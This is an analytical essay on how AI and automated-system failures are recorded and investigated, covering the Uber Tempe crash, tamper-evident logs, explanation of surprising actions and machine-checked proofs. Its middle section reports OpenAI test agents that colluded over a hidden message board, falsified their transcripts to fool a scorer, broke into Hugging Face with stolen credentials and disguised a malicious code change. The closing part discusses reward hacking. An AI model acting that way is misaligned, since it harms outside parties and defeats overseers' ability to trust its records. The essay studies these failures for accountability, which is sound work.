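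Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a limited time, and keeping them longer if an investigation begins or if the agent does risky work such as making financial decisions. Incident reports could include logs with personal details removed, and investigators could request the originals. The originals matter because editing can remove evidence of the cause along with the private information. In the passport case, deleting the contents of every web page would also delete the hidden instruction.

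Privacy can also limit what a recorder should collect. Winfield and colleagues imagine a toy bear with cameras for eyes, whose explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. They also describe a hospital cleaning robot that records its decisions but no personal data. This works because the robot has only a few behaviours. A care robot that must decide whether someone has fallen could hardly explain a mistake without some data about that person.

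A company that faces a claim for compensation may be tempted to alter a record. Winikoff suggests encryption and separate recording hardware as possible protections. The draft for the ethical black box allows data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. Winfield and colleagues admit that this conflicts with their aim of letting the robot use the record to answer "Why did you just do that?" Giving the explainer a read-only copy could resolve the conflict.

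The checksum in the draft offers little protection against deliberate changes. It uses a non-cryptographic function, which is good at detecting accidental damage, but someone who alters an entry can simply calculate a new checksum. A common remedy is to link the entries with a cryptographic function H:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the latest entry and hₙ₋₁ is the code calculated for the entry before it. Changing any entry changes every later code. If the company regularly sends the latest code to an outsider, such as an insurer, it cannot secretly rewrite the entries that the code covers. The outsider learns nothing useful about what those entries contain. The method does not prevent the system from recording false data, so an agent should not have permission to write to or delete its own log.

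Investigators also need access to the record, and the company that controls it often has reasons to refuse. When researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data, the public notices did not include the logs or reasoning text that might have shown why Copilot followed the email's instructions. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies let investigators examine sensitive systems on site or through secure connections. They warn that regulators given this access may lack the technical expertise to use it, and that outside experts who could analyse the data may not be allowed to see it.

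## How investigators get from records to causes

Winikoff's imaginary accident, in which a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian as human, resembles a real one. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike Winikoff's car, this one could not answer questions, so investigators had to work out why the crash happened from its data, the company's files and experiments.

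In July 2026, investigators faced a similar task after language-model agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had written a great deal about their reasons, but OpenAI held most of this material and decided what outsiders could see.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, spent 20 months investigating the crash. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at 71 km/h on a lit road at night when its radar first detected the woman, about 107 metres ahead. The table shows how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go. It is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated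 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the left lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
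| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To predict where an object would go, the software combined its earlier positions, called its tracking history, with a goal typical of its label. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions. But calculating a velocity from positions takes at least two of them:

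v ≈ (p₂ − p₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

With only one position, the software usually predicted that the woman would stay where she was.

Keeping the same label did not help much either. When the software briefly kept classifying her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it had a tracking history again, but it also assumed that her goal was to follow the lane. It therefore expected her to travel beside the car, although she was walking across its path.

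The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. If it had applied that label and kept it, it might have predicted the crossing from her movement. The design accounts for the wrong predictions, but it is less clear how it accounts for the changing labels, because a rule about where pedestrians cross does not explain why the software labelled her a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at the next.

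At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency. Avoiding the woman now required harder braking than Uber allowed, and in such cases the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After that second, the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, but it hit the woman at 63 km/h.

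The recorded speeds make it possible to estimate roughly what this design cost. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and had about 22 metres to go. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the maximum that Uber allowed, it would have reached the woman at

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s

or about 29 km/h. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. Under that limit, the car would still have been doing about 56 km/h, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little.

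### Testing the suspected causes

The log recorded what the software did, but investigators also had to find out whether the crash would still have happened if something had been different. The table shows three of the tests.

| What might have prevented the crash | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive operator | A police officer drove the car slowly towards a colleague with a bicycle, at the same time of night | The driver could see the colleague from 194 metres away |
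| Volvo's own emergency braking, which was off while Uber's software drove | Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk | The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 16 km/h in the other three |
| Better driving software | Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018 | The car recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the crash from happening |

None of these tests reproduced the crash exactly. The police officer knew someone would be there, and Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo and Uber were also testing their own products. Uber had changed several parts of its software at once, so its simulation could not show which change mattered most.

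The tests nevertheless support the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. The operator's case shows that people's explanations of their own behaviour need checking against records too. She told investigators that she had put her personal phone away and had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her report unusual events. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. In the video from inside the car, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. Records from a streaming company showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

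Investigators inferred Uber's organisational failings from interviews, personnel records and company policies, as these failings did not appear in the car's log. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. In autumn 2017 it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could watch video of its operators but rarely did, even though its checks had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in under a year. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash.

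They also found that Uber had trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and several operators said they encountered them routinely. The company therefore knew about a hazard that its software did not account for. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its records of earlier incidents included none in which a car hit a pedestrian. But that record depended partly on operators taking over when the software failed, so it could not show how safe the car would be when nobody was watching the road.

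The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It traced all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed the woman's decision to cross there and the state's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes.

The software's errors appear only indirectly in this list. The NTSB reasoned that software still under development would fail at times, and that the danger depended on the safeguards for catching those failures. In effect, its foil was a test drive in which the operator notices the woman and brakes. The same records also support an explanation with a different foil. An engineer who asks why the car did not brake by itself will find the answer in the labels and the tracking history.

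Investigators could not determine how the woman had reached the middle of the road, or whether she had misjudged the car's speed or expected it to stop. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which can affect perception and judgement. Nobody tested the operator for drugs, but a police specialist who examined her saw no grounds for a test.

### What changed after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed nine months later, its software kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed and treated jaywalking as a possible goal. The software also braked hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 m/s³ to 20 m/s³. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, a second person rode in each car, and a camera monitored whether the person in the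 driver's seat was watching the road.

Less changed outside the company. When the NTSB published its report, Arizona had still not introduced a safety review for companies that wanted to test self-driving cars. The NTSB could recommend a review but could not order one.

US law also bars NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A victim's lawyer would have to establish the cause of a crash like this from other evidence, although Winikoff hoped that the explanation of a failure would help victims get compensation. The agency aims to prevent accidents and does not assign blame. Companies may cooperate more readily with investigators when plaintiffs cannot use the findings against them.

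### Who could investigate the break-in

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face could at first tell that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose model it was. Its staff reconstructed the attack from their own data with the help of GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They identified about 17,600 actions, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. But only OpenAI had the instructions it had given the agents and the reasoning text they had written.

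OpenAI investigated the incident itself and asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help validate its account. It also let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They reported their findings separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

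The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a shared place to leave messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received the contents of this message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' actions and full reasoning text. They could ask for more data and question OpenAI's researchers, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

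Repeated visits improved the findings. The researchers began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that used the message board but did not attack anyone. On the last visit, the researchers received 1,196 transcripts chosen because the agents had used the board. They also learned that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, not a stage of the agents' project as they had thought.

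OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. It agreed to seven questions:

- which models were involved;
- what instructions they had received;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they concealed their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour.

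The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. This left out most of the organisational causes. Under similar terms, the NTSB could have reported that Uber's software discarded the woman's tracking history, but not that Uber rarely checked on its operators.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

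The NTSB also relied on Uber, the company it was investigating, for data from Uber's driving software. But it could compare this data with evidence from Volvo, the police and a streaming company, and it put its factual findings in a public file. Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI for nearly everything, including permission to return.

### A language model as the reader

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average was only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read all 1,300. Wijk and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 worth of computing. They checked samples by hand, but the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow.

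GPT-5.6 Sol made serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of one figure and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Its answers also depended on how it interpreted a question. Under a strict interpretation, at least 20 per cent of the agents had shown interest in altering their transcripts. Looser criteria, which also counted some other kinds of tampering, gave about 50 per cent.

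The model also often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, and had described the change as something harmless. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second review, the model suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

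An agent's reasoning text often includes a justification for its actions. A reader that accepts the justification can summarise the text accurately and still give a misleading account of the action. Wijk and colleagues therefore warned that their examples might make the agents' reasoning look more innocent, and the agents' cooperation more impressive, than they were.

There was a further conflict of interest because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer, such as the one Hugging Face used, might have been less likely to share the agents' outlook, but it could also have been credulous.

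### Records that the agents tried to change

In Tempe, data from Volvo's factory-fitted recorders agreed with Uber's data on how the car had moved. Volvo's recorders did not store the labels that Uber's software gave the woman, so investigators had to rely on Uber for those. But there was no reason to think that the software had falsified its own log.

Some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records because they believed the test's automatic scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which an agent had changed how some of its actions appeared. All the changes they found were small and obvious experiments. For example, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". But their search missed at least one known case, and a more skilful change would have been harder to find.

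They had more success checking whether the records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the message board's activity. Some of the rest had disappeared when the agents' working environments were reset.

The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The reconstructed times were enough to establish the order of the main events, but probably not to show which of two nearly simultaneous actions came first.

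OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control over the system that held it that they could have edited or deleted messages fairly easily. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, but they could not rule it out.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

According to early accounts, the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer of what the agents had left on Hugging Face, also concluded that they had apparently wanted the solution.

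Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", so that the agents could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the answers themselves. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would reject any answer obtained in an unintended way.

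Agents with either motive might have searched the same datasets, so Hugging Face's records alone could hardly have settled the question. Reasoning text is weak evidence on its own, because models often leave out what influenced them, but in this case the agents' behaviour supports it. They already had the answers but did not simply submit them, and before the attack most message board activity concerned ways to deceive the scorer. Some agents even ruined their own chances of passing to learn more about the scorer.

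Wijk and colleagues called their answers preliminary and said they understood this incident less well than simpler ones. The 700 agents may also have had different motives. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be running part of the test. Many others joined after the attack had begun, apparently to help their fellow agents.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set it up to read their transcripts, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. As in Tempe, a false belief helps to explain what happened. The agents were trying to pass the test and believed the scorer would stop them from passing.

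Correcting this belief would not have solved the problem, because the agents would have cheated sooner. The belief explains why they attacked Hugging Face instead of submitting the answers they had, but not why they cheated instead of reporting that they could not do the task. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be done in the intended way, which probably pushed agents towards cheating. But the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They went ahead anyway partly because of their training, which the investigation could not examine.

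Researchers might have learned more by giving the same model only solvable tasks, or telling it that nobody would read its transcript, and counting how often it cheated. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not use it either. This prevented further attacks by that model but also made such experiments impossible.

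In Tempe, investigators could trace the wrong predictions to rules that engineers had designed and could change. Nobody had written a rule telling OpenAI's agents to attack another company. Investigators can therefore trace failures to their causes more easily when the behaviour comes from designed rules than when it is learned. A good record of learned behaviour may show what an agent was trying to do, but not why training produced an agent that would try it.

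### Whether a post-mortem comes too late

One post-mortem can lead to corrections in many systems at once, though it comes too late for people already harmed, such as the woman in Tempe. Uber's other cars of the same model used the same software, so fixing the software's design could protect pedestrians from all of them. Investigating one careless driver does much less to change how other people drive.

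Investigators can also study failures that have not yet hurt anyone. OpenAI's report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May 2026, two months before the break-in. In late June, agents gained full control of an internal software store, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI began a security investigation, paused some of its tests and repaired the weakness. It also replaced the store, which erased the messages agents had left there.

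OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within a day. The company had investigated before the attack on Hugging Face, but repairing one weakness did not stop agents from looking for others. Replacing the store destroyed evidence that might have helped later investigators understand this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

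Uber had warnings too, including video of operators using their phones. In both cases, the company had useful records before the harm occurred but did not learn enough from them. Such warnings are easier to recognise afterwards, and no company can investigate every oddity as thoroughly as a fatal crash. Wijk and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to analyse about a week of activity.

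According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. If companies judge seriousness only by the damage done, they may overlook incidents like the messages in May. The objection remains strong for systems whose first serious failure could be irreparable, because investigators would have only minor incidents to learn from.

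## Why correct but unexpected actions most need explaining

If people mistake a system's correct action for an error, they may lose trust in the system and overrule it or stop using it. Nobody will investigate afterwards, because nobody will know that anything went wrong.

Winikoff argues in The Conversation that surprising but correct behaviour especially needs explaining. People judge an action partly by whether it fits their expectations. As a Harvard Business Review article that Winikoff cites puts it, "we trust things that behave as we expect them to". People will therefore tend to distrust even good software when it departs from their own judgement, as the rescuer does when he receives his odd task. Yet the software can improve on their judgement only when it disagrees with them. If it always recommended what they would have done anyway, it could save them time but not correct their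 mistakes.

People can reasonably distrust a surprising action, because mistakes are surprising too. They need to know how likely the system is to be right when its actions contradict their judgment, which can differ greatly from how often it is right in general.

### How much a disagreement should count

Winikoff put no numbers on this problem. The calculation below is an addition to his argument, and its figures are invented. Suppose that a decision has two options, exactly one of which is right. The system picks the right one with probability r and the person with probability h, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so the probability that the system is right when they disagree is

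r(1 − h) / [r(1 − h) + (1 − r)h]

Suppose a person and a system each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50 per cent, so its overall record of 90 per cent, though accurate, doesn't help the person choose between the two answers.

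| System is right | Person is right | System is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |

A system with a much better record than the person's deserves trust even when it contradicts him, so its actions need less explanation. They also need less explanation if the person is only guessing, as in the last row, because his disagreement is then no evidence against the system. Disagreement is the strongest evidence of a mistake when it comes from an expert, so experts have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

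Suppose now that the system explains its choice and the person checks the explanation. If the choice is right, the explanation survives the check in 80 per cent of cases, and if the choice is wrong, in 20 per cent. For a system and a person who are each right 90 per cent of the time, a surviving explanation raises the probability that the system is right from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 per cent

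If the explanation fails the check, the probability that the system is right falls to 20 per cent. If the person defers to the system only when its explanation passes, he will be right in about 95 per cent of all decisions, and his error rate will fall by more than half.

If an explanation would be equally convincing for a right or a wrong action, it leaves the probability that the action is right at 50 per cent. The person may feel more confident but will still be right only 90 per cent of the time. The argument from surprise therefore supports only explanations that are harder to give for a wrong action than for a right one.

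Many real decisions have more than two options. When the system and the person disagree, both may then be wrong, so the surprising action is slightly less likely to be right than it would be with only two options. Agreement becomes more reassuring, since independent errors rarely lead to the same wrong option when there are many.

### Software that reasons like its users

Designers could avoid surprises by making software reason as its users do, an idea that the physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's study mildly favoured. But they would then give up the unfamiliar solutions that, on Winikoff's reading, Stormont welcomed.

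Software that reasons like a doctor will probably make some of the doctor's mistakes. The table compares two imaginary programs used by a doctor. The doctor and both programs are each right 90 per cent of the time. One program's errors are independent of the doctor's, while the other's often coincide with them. The explanations are as good as in the earlier example, and the doctor accepts a program's answer over her own only when its explanation passes her check.

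| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Program and doctor are both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| They disagree | 18% | 8% |
| They are right when they agree | 99% | 93% |
| Program is right when they disagree | 50% | 50% |
| Doctor is right overall, without explanations | 90% | 90% |
| Doctor is right overall, with explanations | 95% | 92% |

The program that shares the doctor's errors would surprise her less often, and she would probably like it better. But its agreement should reassure her less, and it would correct fewer of her mistakes. Even if the program's explanations always exposed its errors and never failed when it was right, she would be right only 94 per cent of the time.

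Without explanations, neither program improves the doctor's decisions. Software that reasons in its own way is worth having here only if she can tell which of its surprises are good. This supports Winikoff's view that such software needs explaining more. However, a doctor can probably check familiar reasoning more easily, so the program that reasons like her may have better explanations than the table assumes.

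### Move 37

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as exceptionally strong and novel. It is the best-known example of a correct but unexpected action by an AI system, and people still discuss it.

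AlphaGo did not explain move 37. It won the game and then the match, four games to one. People came to admire the move because of these results and their own later analysis, so people can recognise a surprising action as correct without an explanation from the system.

However, one win is weak evidence that a particular move was good, since a strong player can win despite a mistake. AlphaGo also lost the fourth game, so spectators could not assume that its odd moves were always good. Moves in Go are still unusually easy to check, because a game has a clear winner within hours and players can return to the same position and try other moves. A doctor who overrules a program's odd advice usually can't see what would have happened if she had followed it.

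Nobody had to approve AlphaGo's move 37 before it was played. If AlphaGo had been advising a human player, the player might well have chosen a more conventional move, and would then have had no result to show that the advice was good. A record of success can persuade people to accept surprising actions only if someone first lets the system take such actions.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

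Schut and colleagues investigated whether people could learn from the surprising choices of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had found that AlphaZero's neural network represents many human chess concepts, although it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players do not already use.

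AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a pattern of activity in the network that distinguished them. In its basic form, the calculation is

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred continuation, z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one, and v is a list of numbers that represents the concept. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in the list, keeps the concept simple by making many of the numbers zero. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality reverses.

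The method produced many candidate concepts. To test each one, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of it and measured whether that version improved on new examples. This test for teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest with a novelty test, which compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and from human games could reproduce each concept.

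Four grandmasters took part. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, thanks them: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

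| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's continuations and 24 of 51 afterwards. One puzzle shows how a continuation can work as an explanation. A grandmaster wanted to move his bishop directly to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn move to h6, and only then retreated to e3.

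The detour looks pointless because the bishop ends up on the same square. But in one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth much less. The sacrifice works because the advanced pawn has left Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be losing. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

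The continuation answers a contrastive question by telling the grandmaster what the detour gains over his own move. He can check it by looking for better replies for Black, and he would probably notice if the plan worked only because Black blundered. The continuation is therefore harder to give for a bad move than for a good one, as a useful explanation must be. It comes from AlphaZero's own search instead of a separate model, though it leaves out most of that search.

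The evidence that the grandmasters learned particular concepts is weaker. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error seems too small. Those results, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero moves would have helped settle the question, but the researchers made that comparison only for the student program. They call the human results a proof of concept.

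Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of the moves. Sometimes they mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps because they were more used to other strategies. The study measured whether they could find the moves, not whether they trusted AlphaZero, so it supports Winikoff's argument only indirectly. It suggests that explanations can help experts understand some surprising actions if the experts have the time and skill to check them.

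Whether an action is correct can also depend on who has to carry it out. AlphaZero plays as if its opponent will find the best replies, and nothing in its training rewards a quick win. Human players get tired, so when they are ahead they often simplify the game to reduce the risk of a mistake, even if this gives up a little of their advantage. A move that is best for AlphaZero may be a bad choice for a player who cannot calculate well enough to carry out the rest of the plan. That player would be right to reject the move even if he accepted AlphaZero's explanation of it.

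### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes confirm a surprising result without understanding it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems or groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

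One of these results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of the function's "nontrivial" zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model's 199-page manuscript contains a claimed proof that none has a real part above 7/8. If the proof is correct, the standard estimate of how many primes are below x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8).

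Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician who received such a claim from a stranger would have good reason to doubt it. But the proof is written in Lean, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the computer check. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely that the proof establishes a different result by mistake.

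A wrong proof very rarely passes this kind of check. Suppose that Lean proofs exist for 80 per cent of a model's true claims and 0.1 per cent of its false ones. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, a Lean proof raises the probability that it is true to 99.9 per cent. No ordinary explanation is likely to raise it as much, and with a Lean proof the mathematician does not have to follow the argument or trust the company.

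People therefore don't always need a system's reasons to recognise that a surprising action is correct. A proof does give a reason for a result, but a computer can check the steps even if nobody understands why they work. The Next Web describes a case from September 2026 that shows how such checking changes whom people have to trust. OpenAI announced that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, but it had not yet published the proof. Two mathematicians working on related problems, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, published theirs in Lean for anyone to check.

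A computer check confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but mathematicians have to decide whether that statement expresses the problem they meant. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that match for the certified results as a whole. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that mathematicians must judge a result's assumptions and significance, and that some doubt whether the proofs are clear enough for others to build on.

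This last doubt concerns a different benefit of explanation. A certificate can show that a theorem is true, but a mathematician may also want to use the idea behind it on another problem. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Even if that manuscript is correct, he has so far learned only the answer from it.

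Mathematicians have to judge the written argument when a result has no Lean proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged in February that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of the October release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

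Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about errors in the proofs that Lean has not checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. This could help mathematicians estimate how reliable the model is, especially if OpenAI included the model's wrong proofs. Without such an estimate, they don't know how much to trust the model when it contradicts what they expect.

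Reviewing the manuscripts will take a long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his area and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of the manuscripts, he would probably have deleted them. Deleting unreadable proofs from strangers is usually sensible, but it also discards any that are correct.

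OpenAI had supplied more explanation with a smaller release in August 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to the company's statement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, each result came with a Lean certificate and the model's narration of its thinking. In October, only ten of the 372 groups of results had summaries of the model's reasoning. Such narration may leave out what led the model to the proof, but it can still help a reader if its ideas are sound.

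Machine-checked proofs can replace explanations only when someone can state exactly what would make an answer correct. A computer can confirm that a school timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, however strange the timetable looks. It cannot confirm that a patient should have an operation, because nobody can write down everything that makes this the right decision. For most actions people want explained, correctness is similarly hard to specify.

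### Right answers for bad reasons

A correct but surprising result can also mislead people about what a system can do. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had found ten papers that already contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

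Finding the papers was useful, but the announcement could mislead even if the model's answers were correct. A list of supposedly unsolved problems is a flawed test of original mathematics if some of them already have published solutions. Anyone who knew how the model had got its answers would have trusted it more to search the literature and less to do original mathematics.

The case is harder when a system exploits a flaw in a test and the outcome is good. For example, suppose the managers of an office building ask a heating program to keep people warm as cheaply as possible, and they test it for a week during the holidays. Only one room is in use that week, and the program heats that room and leaves the rest cold. This looks like a fault, but everyone stays warm and the heating bill falls by half.

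A program that heats only one room of a building over the holidays may have detected that the other rooms are empty, or it may be heating that room because it contains the thermometer that determines the program's score. The action and the outcome are the same in both cases. But if the program is heating the room for its thermometer, it will leave most of the staff cold when they return.

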